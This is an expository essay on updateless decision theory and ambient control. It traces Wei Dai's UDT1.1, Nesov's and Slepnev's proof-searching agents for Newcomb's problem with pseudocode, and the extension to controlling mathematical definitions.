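Dai called the repaired version UDT1.1 and the original UDT1. Before considering her input, a UDT1.1 agent lists every mapping from inputs to outputs that she could be implementing, works out the expected utility of each, and picks the best one. She then looks up the output it prescribes for the input she received. The numbered-copies game has four such mappings.

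| Mapping | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | A | A | $0 |
| f2 | B | B | $0 |
| f3 | A | B | $10 |
| f4 | B | A | $10 |

The mappings f3 and f4 are tied. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie the same way. If they choose f3, copy 1 returns A and copy 2 returns B.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the two versions side by side. M is the mathematical intuition module, E is a list of execution histories, and both sums run over all such lists:

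UDT1: EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

UDT1.1: EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

In the first formula, M gives the probability of E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. In the second, it gives the probability of E if the algorithm implements the mapping f. The second calculation does not use the input, so the agent can do it once and remember the answer. However, the agent has to compare many more options, since ten possible inputs and two possible outputs give 1,024 mappings. To keep things simple, Dai had presented even UDT1 as a brute-force search, but expected a real agent to do something cleverer.

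The correction also shows that logical dependence between agents does not guarantee coordination. The two copies share their code and preferences, yet reasoning from one's own act to the other copy's act was not enough to coordinate them. UDT1.1 solves this by having each copy choose for both, which works only when the agents have the same code and want the same things. Dai worried that for agents with different code and different aims, the general problem of reaching a good and fair outcome might have no solution. He later gave a harder case, in which two agents who differ only in their preferences must make opposite choices. One way of doing so gives them 4 and 5, the other gives them 5 and 4, and matching choices give them nothing. He could find no principled way for them to pick between the first two outcomes.

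A comment on *Towards a New Decision Theory* raises a related worry with a puzzle in which Omega asks two people each to design an AI. The AIs will face Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and then a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against each other, with their source code hidden. Each designer gets his own AI's total score. If it is rational for the designers themselves to defect in such a dilemma, each should make his AI defect too, even if this requires an exception to an otherwise updateless algorithm. The comment suggests avoiding the exception by having the AI return whatever its creator would have written for the given input, with unlimited time to fill in a table of best responses. Such an AI pays in the mugging, but whether it cooperates depends on whether the designers' choices are linked, and two AIs can reason alike even if their designers did not.

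### Nesov's misreading

AlephNeil's post also led to the exchange that separated explicit control from ambient control. The post draws each problem as a tree with three kinds of branching point. The player chooses at the first kind, nature chooses with fixed probabilities at the second, and "telepathic robots" act at the third. The robots' behaviour depends mechanically on the player's strategy, whether or not she has carried it out yet. On this account, UDT means choosing the strategy with the highest expected utility over the whole tree, without first cutting off the branches that the player's observations exclude. In Parfit's hitchhiker, suppose rescue is worth 10, paying costs 1, and being left in the desert is worth 0. Once the player is in the city, keeping the money is worth 10 and paying is worth 9. Over the whole tree, the strategy of paying gets 9 and keeping the money gets 0, because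 a player with that strategy is left in the desert.

The person drawing the tree decides which branching points to assign to robots. Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion would have nearly the same tree, but AlephNeil separates them by assigning the lesion's branching point to nature. His reason is that the lesion is supposed to interfere with the player's source code, whereas UDT starts from a clean slate and determines what the code should be. One commenter, who otherwise thought the post an excellent summary, said that reframing the lesion to get the right answer "seems like cheating". The complaint has some force, since AlephNeil got the right verdict by deciding, before he drew the tree, that the lesion does not depend on the player's strategy.

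In his first comment on the subject, Nesov took this to be how UDT itself works. He wrote that UDT only accepts a problem statement that lists where the agent appears, and does not search the world for copies of her. UDT will not detect that another agent follows the same decision process unless the problem statement includes that fact, even if the two agents have identical source code.

AlephNeil replied by asking whether a UDT agent would take both boxes if the predictor in Newcomb's problem examined a program T instead of S, and T happened to have the same source code as S. AlephNeil also asked whether a faculty of mathematical intuition shouldn't at least be able to notice that two programs have the same code. Nesov answered that this fell outside UDT, and that somebody had to settle it by hand before stating the problem formally.

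Dai then corrected him, explaining that the agent was meant to know her own source code. She is supposed to take account of copies, predictions and anything else logically related to her without being told where they are, though she does not run a separate search for copies. Dai thought his notation had caused the confusion. In his example programs, he always wrote "S" for the actual text of the agent's program, but readers could take the letter for a special label meaning "the agent is here".

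Nesov conceded the point and wrote that UDT was "secretly ambient control", stated slightly less formally. He had described what he took to be Dai's theory as "explicit updateless control", in which someone writes the world as a function of the agent's code or decisions. He now said that only Dai's toy examples have this form. The search for the points from which the agent controls the world belongs to the mathematical intuition module, as AlephNeil had suggested.

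The mistake was easy to make because the counterfactual mugging program names S both where the agent acts and where Omega predicts her. A reader who works through the example never has to find where the program depends on S. But the definition of logical consequences in the same post already covers AlephNeil's T, since T always gives the same output as S.

### Two features that come apart

UDT therefore combines two ideas. The agent still considers possibilities that her observations seem to exclude, and she works out for herself what depends on her output. An agent can do either without the other. Nesov's wiki entry *Ambient Decision Theory*, on the variant of UDT that replaces the module with formal logic, also treats these as separate aspects of the theory.

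| | Someone supplies the dependence | The agent finds the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| She discards what she has seen to be false | TDT, with a causal graph provided | An agent who uses Dai's module after striking out the programs that X excludes |
| She keeps every possibility | AlephNeil's trees | UDT as Dai intended it |

*Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) gives an example of updatelessness in which the agent doesn't have to discover what her decision affects. It treats counterfactual mugging as a case where her decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe "by assumption", and where the two are also assumed to have equal weight. She can then see that paying is better without looking at Omega's code. But she would not know what to do if she were given the code without the assumption that her decision affects both universes.

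An agent can discover dependence without being updateless, for example if she rules out every program that her memories and observations contradict before using Dai's module. In the twins' prisoner's dilemma, she plays against a program that somebody else wrote in a different style, and nobody tells her that it is her twin. Her module examines its code and finds that it always returns what S returns, so she cooperates and gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Updating doesn't hurt her here, because the other player is in the world she observes. In counterfactual mugging, the same agent refuses to pay. Her module may analyze Omega_Predict perfectly, but Omega uses that program only if the coin lands tails, and she ruled out the tails run when she saw heads.

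The familiar puzzles therefore test different things. In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees nothing before she chooses that would lead her to rule out a possibility, so updatelessness makes no difference, and the difficulty is connecting the prediction with her choice. Paying in counterfactual mugging requires updatelessness, however the agent learns of the connection. A person can accept ambient control and still think it is foolish to pay Omega. Those who would pay may be relying on a dependence that was given to them in the description of the problem.

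### What the module has to know

An agent who looks for things that depend on S must first know what S is. Dai intended her to know it through *quining*, a programming trick that lets a program reconstruct its own text. Commenters under AlephNeil's post asked how she could check that the text was hers. If someone altered her code but left the quining part unchanged, she would go on reasoning about the wrong program. The commenter who raised this case saw no way to detect the change without an outside device that reads her code back to her.

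People are in an even worse position, because they have no source code to consult. One participant in the discussion suggested that the consequences of a person choosing an option are whatever follows if every being with the same memories and experiences chooses it. Another commenter objected that he and Bob might have identical experiences, but he might have hidden software that makes him defect while Bob has none. The suggested rule would then treat their choices as linked when they are not.

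Even correct self-knowledge can cause problems for an agent. *Identity and quining in UDT* describes an "anti-Newcomb" problem in which Omega simulates what a UDT agent would do in the player's place, rather than simulating the player. A UDT agent therefore faces the usual Newcomb problem, takes one box and gets $1,000,000. The simulated UDT agent also takes one box when the player is a causal decision theorist, so he finds the large box full, takes both and gets $1,001,000. The post counts this against letting an agent locate herself purely by her source code, since the builder of a robot knows where the robot is. But a UDT agent who took both boxes would find the large one empty, because her simulated counterpart would have done the same. She misses the extra $1,000 because she is a UDT agent, and no other choice would have won it.

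The greater difficulty is that UDT places so few conditions on the module M. As McAllister states the theory, M must give non-negative probabilities that add up to 1 for each input and output. The formalism does not even specify how much of the programs' code the module can read. A module that gives the opaque box in Newcomb's problem the same probability of being full whichever output it considers satisfies these conditions. With this module, Dai's sum gives the same results as CDT, so the agent takes both boxes. The formula for UDT thus does not settle even the case that motivated it. One-boxing follows only if we also assume that a good module would connect the prediction with S.

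In the numbered-copies game, the same freedom lets a defender of UDT1 rescue it by choosing the right module. If copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A, then copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, they win the money, and both beliefs are true. This proves that some UDT1 agents can win the game. But whoever picked those beliefs already knew what the copies should do, and the opposite pair of beliefs would have worked equally well. The same method could produce a module that makes an agent take the worst available option in any problem. To count as an explanation, the module would have to be a general procedure that works from the programs themselves, and nobody had one.

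Drescher had asked whether the predictor's procedure, S1, would change along with S. Dai's definition of logical consequences implies that it would, provided that the two always agree. But the definition includes no method for recognising that they do, or for assigning probabilities when the agent is unsure.

Dai acknowledged this, but his proposal still made progress. In TDT, whoever drew the graph decided which things depended on the agent. In UDT, the question is what follows from the text of two programs, and an agent can get the answer wrong, just as it can make a mistake in arithmetic. The agent still lacked a method for finding the answer. One candidate was to drop the probabilities and have the agent search for proofs.

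## Ambient control of programs without inputs (2010)

In August 2010, Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor, specified an agent of this kind in *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (Slepnev 2010). The agent and the world containing it are short, deterministic computer programs. The program agent() returns a whole number representing an action, and world() runs agent() and returns the resulting utility. The agent has the source code of both programs, so it faces no randomness or hidden facts. The task is to write a single agent() that makes world() return as high a number as possible across many different worlds that its programmer has not seen in advance.

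Neither program takes an input. Nesov calls such a program *constant*, because its code alone determines its output. A control problem normally has a variable that the agent can set and a rule for how the outcome depends on it. Here there is no such variable, and the number world() returns is as fixed as the sum of 2 and 3. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, explains how an agent can still have ambient control of such a program. Slepnev credits Nesov with the idea, and Nesov takes his main example from Slepnev's post.

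### An agent that searches for proofs

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. Let 1 stand for taking only the opaque box and 2 for taking both. In slightly simplified code, the world is:

```
world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() == 2, otherwise 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if agent() == 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The first line is the prediction, which the predictor makes by running agent(). The second line is the agent's own act. The agent works as follows.

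1. Go through every proof up to some maximum length in a formal theory such as Peano arithmetic.
2. Keep each theorem of the form "if agent() returns a, then world() returns u".
3. When the search ends, pick the theorem with the largest u.
4. Return the action a that appears in it.

Two theorems of this form are easy to prove. If agent() returns 2, the opaque box holds nothing and the extra is 1,000, so world() returns 1,000. If agent() returns 1, the opaque box holds 1,000,000 and there is no extra, so world() returns 1,000,000. Both proofs use only the code of world(), not that of agent(). The agent therefore returns 1 and gets the million.

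One reader worried that the agent would never finish. If world() were a prisoner's dilemma between two identical agents, each might simulate the other forever. Slepnev answered that his agent only reads the code of world() and itself, without running either, and checks a finite list of proofs. It therefore always stops, though it may not find a useful theorem. In that case, he suggested, it could return zero or act at random. He agreed that the algorithm is completely impractical.

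### Three codings of Newcomb's problem

In world(), the agent appears by name in both places where its choice matters. Nesov rewrites the program so that the predictor uses a different method:

```
world2():
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2, otherwise 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if agent() == 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The code of agent2() need not resemble that of agent(), but the two compute the same output, and the agent knows this. The third coding takes the agent's action as a parameter:

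```
world3(action):
    opaque = 0 if agent2() == 2, otherwise 1000000
    extra  = 1000 if action == 2, otherwise 0
    return opaque + extra
```

Here `action` is whatever `agent()` returns. In all three codings, the agent gets a million dollars if it returns 1 and a thousand if it returns 2. The codings differ only in how much of the dependence on the agent is visible in the code.

The first case is an agent that counts only the marked entry points, the places where the text contains agent() or action. world() has two. Setting both to 1 gives 1,000,000 and setting both to 2 gives 1,000, so the agent takes one box. In world2(), the only marked point is in the second line. The agent treats agent2() as an unknown but fixed number, so it reasons as CDT does in the original story: taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever agent2() returns. The agent therefore takes both, and because agent2()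 computes the same output, the opaque box is empty. The calculation for world3(action) is identical.

An agent that derives every dependence starts from the fact that agent2() and agent() return the same number. The total is therefore 1,000,000 if agent() returns 1 and 1,000 if it returns 2. The agent takes one box in all three codings.

| Coding | Marked entry points | Counting only these | Deriving every dependence |
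|---|---|---|---|
| world() | The prediction and the act | One box: $1,000,000 | One box: $1,000,000 |
| world2() | The act | Both boxes: $1,000 | One box: $1,000,000 |
| world3(action) | The act, as a parameter | Both boxes: $1,000 | One box: $1,000,000 |

Taken at face value, world3(action) illustrates causal control. The agent sets its physical act, and the prediction is part of the background. The two marked calls in world() illustrate explicit acausal control, because the author has written agent() into the prediction, much as someone drawing a graph for TDT adds an arrow from C to the prediction. In world2(), the agent needs ambient control. The prediction depends on its choice just as much as in world(), but the agent must discover this by reasoning about two programs.

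This also gives a partial answer to Drescher, who had asked why the predictor's procedure S1 should change along with the agent's procedure S. An agent facing world2() needs only the theorem that agent() and agent2() have equal outputs, and doesn't have to decide whether they count as one computation. Nesov's example assumes that the agent has this theorem. An agent that couldn't prove it and didn't otherwise know it would have no proof connecting its action to the contents of the box. In a related discussion of two identical players, Slepnev called the requirement that their equivalence be derivable from the program "a very strong condition", though one that a program can meet.

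A reader of Nesov's post proposed a simpler agent that would replace the call to agent() with each possible action, run the world, and return the action with the highest payoff. Nesov replied by pointing to world2(), where substituting an action for agent() leaves agent2() unchanged. If agent2() returned 1, actions 1 and 2 would give 1,000,000 and 1,001,000. If it returned 2, they would give 0 and 1,000. The agent would pick 2 either way, so agent2() must also return 2, and the agent gets $1,000. Substitution works in world(), though, where all the calls are visible. Slepnev answered "Admittedly, not much" when a reader of his own post asked what proof search adds in such cases.

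Nesov also described a version with no marked entry points. The predictor runs agent1(), the program for the act runs agent2(), and the agent knows its own code as agent3(). An agent that looked for its own name or text in this world would conclude that its choice makes no difference. But if it can prove that agent1() and agent2() both return what agent3() returns, it can reason as before and take one box. The name "ambient control" refers to the fact that the agent has no given location from which it acts and must find out where its decision has effects.

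### Explicit dependence bias

Nesov concludes that a problem statement should define only the agent and the thing to be controlled, and leave the agent to work out how the outcome depends on its decision. He argues that stating a dependence can do harm because it tempts the solver to favour that dependence over others that matter just as much, which he calls *explicit dependence bias*. In world3(action), the parameter draws attention to the act and away from agent2(), even though the prediction determines whether the agent gets a million dollars and the act is worth only a thousand.

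His remedy is to remove the parameter before starting:

1. Take the program with its parameter, world3(action).
2. Plug in the program that supplies the parameter, which gives world3(agent()). This is now a constant program, which Nesov writes as world3′().
3. Forget where the two pieces were joined.
4. Work out from scratch how the output of world3′() depends on what agent() returns.

Replacing world3 with its code shows that world3′() is equivalent to world2(). The agent then finds both dependences, through the act and through the prediction, and takes one box.

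This is a good argument against treating a list of dependences as complete, but a weaker one against stating any dependence at all. The parameter in world3(action) describes a real effect of the agent's choice, and an agent that kept it while also looking for other links would do just as well with slightly less work. Nesov's remedy is still safe, since it deletes a link that the agent can easily recover. TDT offers no comparable protection against a missing arrow.

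### How a choice can settle a fixed output

The code of world2() already determines its output, so saying that an agent controls world2() still sounds odd. Nesov begins his explanation by distinguishing what the code determines from what the agent can infer. The agent knows some logical facts and can infer others, but it usually cannot infer the output of world2() before it acts.

The agent also cannot usually infer statements about its own decision, such as "agent() returns 1", but it can make them true or false by choosing what to return. If it can prove that "agent() returns 1" implies "world2() returns 1,000,000", then returning 1 makes both statements true.

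Some theorems therefore serve as reasons for action. Nesov calls them *moral arguments*, and writes the agent so that proving one leads it to perform the associated action. For world2(), where agent() can return only 1 or 2, the moral argument for returning 1 is:

[agent() = 1 → world2() = 1,000,000] and [agent() = 2 → world2() = 1,000]

The arrow is the material conditional. Once the agent returns 1, the second conditional is true because its premise is false, so it implies nothing about what world2() returns. The first conditional has a true premise, so its conclusion must also be true. The agent used both conditionals to compare its options, but only the one about the action it takes has to be non-trivially true.

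The output was always going to be 1,000,000, because agent() was always going to search for proofs and return 1. The agent therefore hasn't changed the output from one number to another, but this doesn't make the search pointless. A program that skipped the search because "the output is already fixed", and took both boxes, would be a different program, and a predictor that matched it would have left the box empty.

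Nobody therefore has to specify what would happen if the agent acted differently. The usual table for Newcomb's problem has a payoff for every combination of act and prediction, including the two in which the predictor is wrong. By contrast, world2() defines a single number, which the agent wants to be large. Because of the conditional about two-boxing, the agent also seems to assign a value to an imaginary world in which it takes both boxes. On Nesov's account, this appearance comes from the form of the moral argument, and the agent values only the actual outcome.

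### Why untaken actions look possible

When the agent returns 1, the statement "agent() returns 2" is as false as "2 + 3 = 6". In standard logic, a false statement implies every statement, so it is surprising that the agent finds only the sensible theorem that taking both boxes yields $1,000, and not also a theorem that it yields $1 billion.

Slepnev argued that the agent's own decision rule prevents this. A reader set out his argument in steps. Let x be the action the agent returns, and y the other action.

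1. The agent returns the action with the best proved outcome, so no proved outcome for y is better than the best one for x.
2. The statement "agent() returns x" is true. If the formal theory proves no falsehoods, the agent can prove only one outcome for x, namely the number that world() really returns.
3. Suppose the agent could prove two different outcomes for y, such as 1,000 and 2,000. Then "agent() returns y" would imply a contradiction, and a contradiction implies anything. With a few more lines of proof, the agent would find that y leads to a billion.
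4. A billion would beat the outcome for x, so the agent would return y. But it returns x, so there cannot be two provable outcomes for y.

The agent therefore finds no theorems of this kind except the two easy ones, and it takes one box. The argument assumes that the limit on proof length is high enough to allow the extra lines in step 3.

To the agent, each action comes with one outcome, and each pair looks like a description of a possible world. All but one of these worlds are logically impossible, but the agent never finds the contradictions. This is the reduction of "could" in Slepnev's title. His agent is deterministic and has its complete source code, but it still compares several things it "could" do.

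One reader wondered why the agent doesn't go through the same four steps itself, conclude that it will take one box, and so discover that two-boxing is impossible. He then realized that the steps assume the formal theory is consistent. The agent cannot prove this because, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. An outsider who assumes consistency can predict the agent's choice by an argument that the agent cannot complete.

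Another reader showed that relying on true statements would not be enough. Suppose that world() returns 1,000 if agent() returns 1, and 5 otherwise. In place of proofs, the agent relies on a source of probable statements, like Dai's mathematical intuition module. A malicious source gives a probability of 99% to each of these statements:

- If agent() returns 1, world() returns 1.
- If agent() returns 2, world() returns 5.

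The agent returns 2 and gets 5 when it could have had 1,000. Both statements are then true, the first because its premise is false, so checking the source's statements for truth would reveal no error. Slepnev took this to mean that the difference between truth and provability may be "the heart of decision theory". His agent avoids this trap because it can prove from the code that returning 1 leads to 1,000. If it could also prove that returning 1 leads to 1, it would have a contradiction and could prove that returning 1 leads to any number.

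The same reader pointed out that Slepnev's argument shows that the theorem about the chosen action comes true, but not that the theorem about the other action describes what would have happened. The reader also doubted that the question of what would have happened has a clear meaning apart from what the search finds. A causal decision theorist can reasonably object, since on her view rational choice depends on what would happen under each act. Slepnev's agent gets the million in Newcomb's problem without an account of this, but its success leaves open whether it reasoned correctly about the option it turned down.

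### Why the agent must not know its action in advance

The agent can only compare its options while it does not know which one it will take. Suppose that, partway through its search, it proves the true statement that it will return 1 in world2():

1. Since 1 is not 2, it can also prove that agent() does not return 2.
2. "agent() returns 2" is now provably false, so it can prove "if agent() returns 2, world2() returns 1,000,000,000".
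3. A billion is more than a million, so its rule tells it to return 2.
4. But it had proved that it returns 1. Peano arithmetic can prove the output of any program that stops, so the theory also proves that agent() returns 2, and is therefore inconsistent.

Starting from "agent() returns 2" leads to the same problem, except that the agent then returns 1. So if the theory is consistent, the agent cannot prove what it will do while it still has time to act on the proof. A reader of Nesov's post noted that the one possible exception is a proof found at the end of the search, when there is no room left to extend it.

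Telling the agent its action from outside would not help, because the agent would then do something else. If a programmer added "agent() returns 1" as an axiom, the agent would return 2 in pursuit of the imaginary billion, and if the axiom were "agent() returns 2", it would return 1. The method therefore works only if the agent does not know its decision in advance. This ignorance is unsurprising, since what the agent does depends on what it finds out about the consequences.

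An attempt by one of Slepnev's readers to restate the whole setup in pure logic shows how easily this condition can fail. He used three axioms:

- The agent takes one box or both boxes.
- Either it takes one box and gets $1,000,000, or it takes both and gets $1,000.
- If one action leads to a better outcome than another, the agent does not take the worse action.

These axioms imply that the agent takes one box, but they also lead to a contradiction, which the reader did not see. Once one-boxing is a theorem, so is "if the agent takes both boxes, it gets a billion dollars". By the third axiom, the agent then does not take one box, which contradicts the first theorem. The reply in the discussion was that the rule for choosing must stay outside the theory. The agent's program applies the rule to the theorems it finds, but the agent must not use the rule as a premise in finding them. The second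 axiom has a different fault, since it states the dependence that the agent was supposed to discover.

A similar confusion arose under Nesov's post, where a reader thought the agent had an axiom for deducing "agent() returns 1" from the moral argument. Nesov replied that it needs no axiom, because the program acts when it has the proof. In 2012 another reader objected to Nesov's remark that the agent normally can't derive a contradiction from one of its actions. Proof by contradiction is a standard technique, and the reader saw no reason why the agent shouldn't use it to rule out an action. Nesov agreed that the inference is valid, but it would let the agent prove any outcome for the excluded action, so the agent could no longer meaningfully compare outcomes. He mentioned a later repair, in which the agent performs any action that it proves it will not perform.

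### Which worlds the method covers

Slepnev intended his agent for worlds that respond only to what it returns. If world() reads the agent's source code or measures how long it takes to decide, no agent can do well in every case, because for any design someone could write a world that recognises and punishes it. Yudkowsky placed the same restriction on TDT.

A different objection is that the everyday notion of "could" doesn't need proofs. One reader pointed to the ideal gas law, under which doubling the temperature of a gas at a fixed volume would double its pressure. Nobody thinks determinism makes this claim mysterious. Another reader explained that this kind of supposition goes wrong when an agent uses it to choose. The agent takes the state of the world at the moment of decision, replaces itself with a version that has decided differently, and runs the laws of physics forward. If the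 agent is playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, this replacement leaves the copy unchanged, so the agent defects.

The first reader accepted that a decision theory may need logical suppositions, but thought they should supplement the physical ones. A person has no access to her source code, so she can suppose first that she will do A and then that she will do B without contradicting herself. She can also have good reason to believe that A would turn out better without being able to prove it. This seems right about people, but Slepnev had claimed less than the objection assumes. He wrote that his result explains only suppositions about oneself, and that an agent reasoning about another agent in the same way "will fail miserably".

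The need for proofs is a more serious restriction. As a reader of Nesov's post observed, the most pressing problem is how the agent should act in worlds too complicated for it to prove the relevant statements in a reasonable time. Nobody knew how to build Dai's module, which was meant for such cases. Slepnev's agent has a complete algorithm but can't express that an outcome is merely likely.

A commenter on Slepnev's post tried to relax the method. The agent would look for theorems of the form "if X is true and agent() returns a, then world() returns u", where X is an assumption it has not proved. It would then give more weight to theorems with shorter assumptions and add up the weighted utilities. Slepnev noticed that X could be the statement "false", which is very short and implies any utility, so it would dominate the calculation.

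Observations fit into the framework more easily. Several readers asked whether world() could pass information to the agent, such as which of two players it is. Nesov suggested treating the agent's output as a program that takes inputs. The agent would then choose an entire policy, as in UDT1.1, and agent() and world() would still take no inputs. The method does not require world() to be runnable on a computer, since the agent never runs it and only proves things from its definition.

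## Control of mathematical definitions (2010–2011)

In a follow-up post of October 2010, Nesov concluded that if the agent only proves things about world() and never runs it, what it controls need not be a program. A list of axioms can also define a number. His generalised agent starts from a definition of what it will do and a separate definition of how good the result will be, and must work out how the result depends on the action. Nesov's wiki entry on ambient decision theory describes this as controlling which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines.

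### Two constants and a preference

The agent reasons in a background theory, which could be Peano arithmetic or ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Nesov adds two new symbols to the theory, with axioms that define them:

- A is the actual action. If the agent is a program, the axioms for A describe that program, and A is the number it returns.
- U is the actual utility, the value of what really happens.

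A and U are both constants, like the symbol for 7. The agent now acts on moral arguments of the form "A = 1 → U = 1,000,000", which no longer need to refer to any program's code. One reader objected that definitions cannot extend a theory, because they add no theorems. Nesov answered that they add no theorems in the old vocabulary but do add theorems containing the new symbols.

Nesov calls the axioms that define U the agent's *preference*. Decision theorists normally use that word for a ranking of possible outcomes, and describe the world separately. Nesov's definition of U has to specify both how the world works and what is valuable in it. The definitions of A and U together make up the whole decision problem.

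His first version used a symbol O for the outcome, which could be an infinite set or any other mathematical structure. He replaced it with U because the agent uses outcomes only to rank its options. Any correct definition of A will also do, even one that gives no method for calculating the action.

But the agent still needs some way to act, so it has a list of formulas that it can recognise as text and carry out, such as "1" for taking one box. The formula "A" is not on the list. It correctly names whatever the agent will do, but "do A" gives no more guidance than "do what you are going to do". Similarly, "A = A → U = U" is true but is not a moral argument.

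### True, provable and proved

Nesov distinguishes three ideas that are easily confused. A statement of arithmetic is *true* if it holds for the ordinary whole numbers. It is *provable* if a proof of any length exists. The agent *proves* it only if it finds a proof before acting. The agent might stop searching after a fixed number of steps, when its time runs out, or once it has proved any statement from a set it counts as sufficient.

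Suppose that the background theory proves no falsehoods and that the agent will take one box in Newcomb's problem, with a perfect predictor.

| Statement | True | Provable | Proved before the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2 → U = 1,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A = 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A = 2 → U = 1,000,000,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The background theory is consistent | Yes | No | No |

A proof that A = 1 exists because the agent's program stops. Nesov noted that even Robinson arithmetic, a very weak fragment of Peano arithmetic, can prove the output of such a program. The agent acts without having found this proof. A proof of U's value is not guaranteed to exist, because U's axioms may leave that value undecided if they do not describe a program.

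The agent must not know its action in advance, because it could then prove that any other action leads to a billion dollars. Nesov showed that knowing the outcome can do the same damage:

1. Suppose the agent learns that U = 1,000,000 while it still has time to reason.
2. It also proves from the definitions that A = 2 → U = 1,000.
3. Putting these together, it proves that if A = 2, then U is both 1,000 and 1,000,000. That is a contradiction, and a contradiction implies anything, including U = 1,000,000,000.
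4. The agent takes both boxes in pursuit of the billion. Its theory can then prove that A = 2, and so it can also prove the contradiction.

A consistent agent therefore cannot learn the outcome before it chooses if the outcome provably depends on its choice. If every action leads to the same outcome, knowing that outcome in advance does no harm.

### Deriving the utility function

In most of decision theory, the problem includes a function from acts to outcomes, and the agent looks for the act that gives the highest value. Nesov's agent has to derive this function. For example, in the version of Newcomb's problem with no marked entry points, the agent knows itself as agent3(), the predictor runs agent1(), and agent2() carries out the act.

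- **Agent:** A = agent3(). The possible actions are 1 (one box) and 2 (both boxes).
- **Preference:** U = b + e. Here b is 1,000,000 if agent1() = 1 and 0 otherwise, and e is 1,000 if agent2() = 2 and 0 otherwise.

The symbol A does not appear in the definition of U. The agent proceeds as follows.

1. It proves that agent1() = A and agent2() = A.
2. It substitutes A for both programs in the definition of U. This gives U = F(A), where F(1) = 1,000,000 and F(2) = 1,000.
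3. It sees that F(1) is larger and returns 1.

Most of the work is in steps 1 and 2, which are already done in a textbook problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) later described the same difficulty using a character called Emmy, who is made of the same pieces as her environment. Emmy is not given a function to optimise, only an environment that contains her.

Once the agent has F, it no longer needs the original preference, because the background theory, the definition of A and the moral arguments are enough to define U. A reader asked what was gained from this view, since the agent does start from the preference. Nesov replied that it shows what the reasoning is for. The agent begins with U defined separately from A and ends with an equivalent definition in terms of A. A single function also helps when there are many actions, because the agent can look for the maximum of F without proving a separate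 theorem about each one.

### What counts as a utility function

Under Nesov's requirements for a utility function F, the agent must be able to prove that F(A) = U. For each possible action x, it must also be able to prove that F(x) equals some particular possible utility.

The requirement of particular values rules out a useless function that returns U whatever the action. Such a function satisfies F(A) = U trivially, but tells the agent nothing about its options. The same requirement also rules out a function that a causal decision theorist would take seriously:

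H(x) = b + 1,000 if x = 2, and H(x) = b if x = 1

The agent can prove that H(A) = U, but it cannot determine the value of H(1) or H(2) because it does not know whether the opaque box is full, and finding out would reveal its own action. H therefore does not count as a utility function, so the agent cannot use it to argue that two-boxing is worth $1,000 more "whatever b is".

This seems too quick. Nesov's reason for the requirement is that the agent could not otherwise reason about U, but the agent can see that H(2) is greater than H(1) without knowing b. A better defence of F is that H treats b as the same for both actions, and so leaves out the theorem, which the agent has proved, that agent1() returns whatever A is. The causal decision theorist will answer that this theorem tells the agent what it may infer about b, and that rational choice should hold b fixed anyway. So the definition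 of a utility function presupposes the one-boxer's view and does not resolve the old dispute.

Given this requirement, Nesov argues that there can be only one utility function. If two such functions, F and G, disagreed about action 2, the agent could prove two different outcomes for it, and therefore that A is not 2. As long as the agent cannot prove any of its actions impossible, F and G must agree everywhere. The later repair, which Nesov mentioned under his earlier post, secures this condition by having the agent perform any action that it proves it will not perform. If such an agent proved A ≠ 2, it would return 2, and its theory would then also prove A = 2. The agent therefore cannot prove A ≠ 2 if its theory is consistent.

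This result is odd because the equation F(A) = U concerns the value of F only at the action the agent really takes, yet it settles the value of F at every other action. Consider a function with G(1) = 1,000,000 and G(2) = 0. Since the agent takes one box, G(A) = U is true, and the theory can prove it. But the agent cannot prove it in time, because G(A) equals F(A) only if A is not 2. An outside reasoner with the same axioms and a longer search would accept both F and G. The uniqueness therefore depends on the agent's ignorance of its own action, not only on the two definitions.

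One reader suggested a construction without this dependence. The agent would model the world as a function world(X), where X ranges over possible agents. It would prove what the best possible agent would do, and then do the same. The agent could then prove what it was going to do without creating a contradiction, and the rule of choosing the best action would become part of the theory. But somebody has to decide where X enters the world, and Nesov wanted the agent to find that out itself.

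### What the post left open

The argument that an agent cannot know its own action assumes that the agent has enough time left to exploit that knowledge. Nesov had not formalised this condition, and he put it first on his list of open problems. A reader of the list doubted that an agent could do much without a utility function. He was more interested in the problems about instrumental values and agents in games, and agreed with Nesov that one problem was impossible.

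He also raised a problem of his own, about how real agents must simplify their decisions. If two strategies give the same result in 99% of situations, it makes sense to compare them only on the rest. But whenever he tried to formalise this shortcut, the resulting agent lost at Newcomb's problem. This is probably because the contents of the opaque box seem to be the same for both acts. If the agent cancels them out before working out what depends on its choice, the only difference left is the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes.

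### Is anything exempt?

Nesov concluded that, in principle, "nothing is exempt from ambient control" because one can give an axiomatic definition of anything. Ambient control requires only what Nesov calls logical determinism, meaning that the definition settles what it defines. The controlled thing does not have to contain the agent, be a process that unfolds in time, or even be deterministic.

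The claim sounds less extravagant once it is clear how little it promises. Nesov calls the outcomes that appear in the agent's moral arguments its *possible worlds*. They may be a small part of what the definition of U seems to allow. For instance, every whole number might be a possible outcome, while all the agent's possible worlds are prime numbers. How much control the agent has depends on how many possible worlds it finds:

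- Let U be 1 if 7 is prime and 0 otherwise. The agent can prove that U = 1 whatever it does. It finds one possible world and has no influence.
- Let U be a digit of pi too remote for the agent to calculate. It proves nothing about U under any action, so it finds no possible worlds.
- Let U be 1 if a certain program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. The program calculates what the agent returns, then stops if the answer is 1 and loops if it is 2. The agent finds two possible worlds and can choose between them.

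All three are questions of pure mathematics. Nesov claims that the agent should not rule out control over something because it is mathematical, distant or already fixed, and has to look at the definition instead. Most definitions will turn out like the first two, and Nesov says that some are constant with respect to a given agent.

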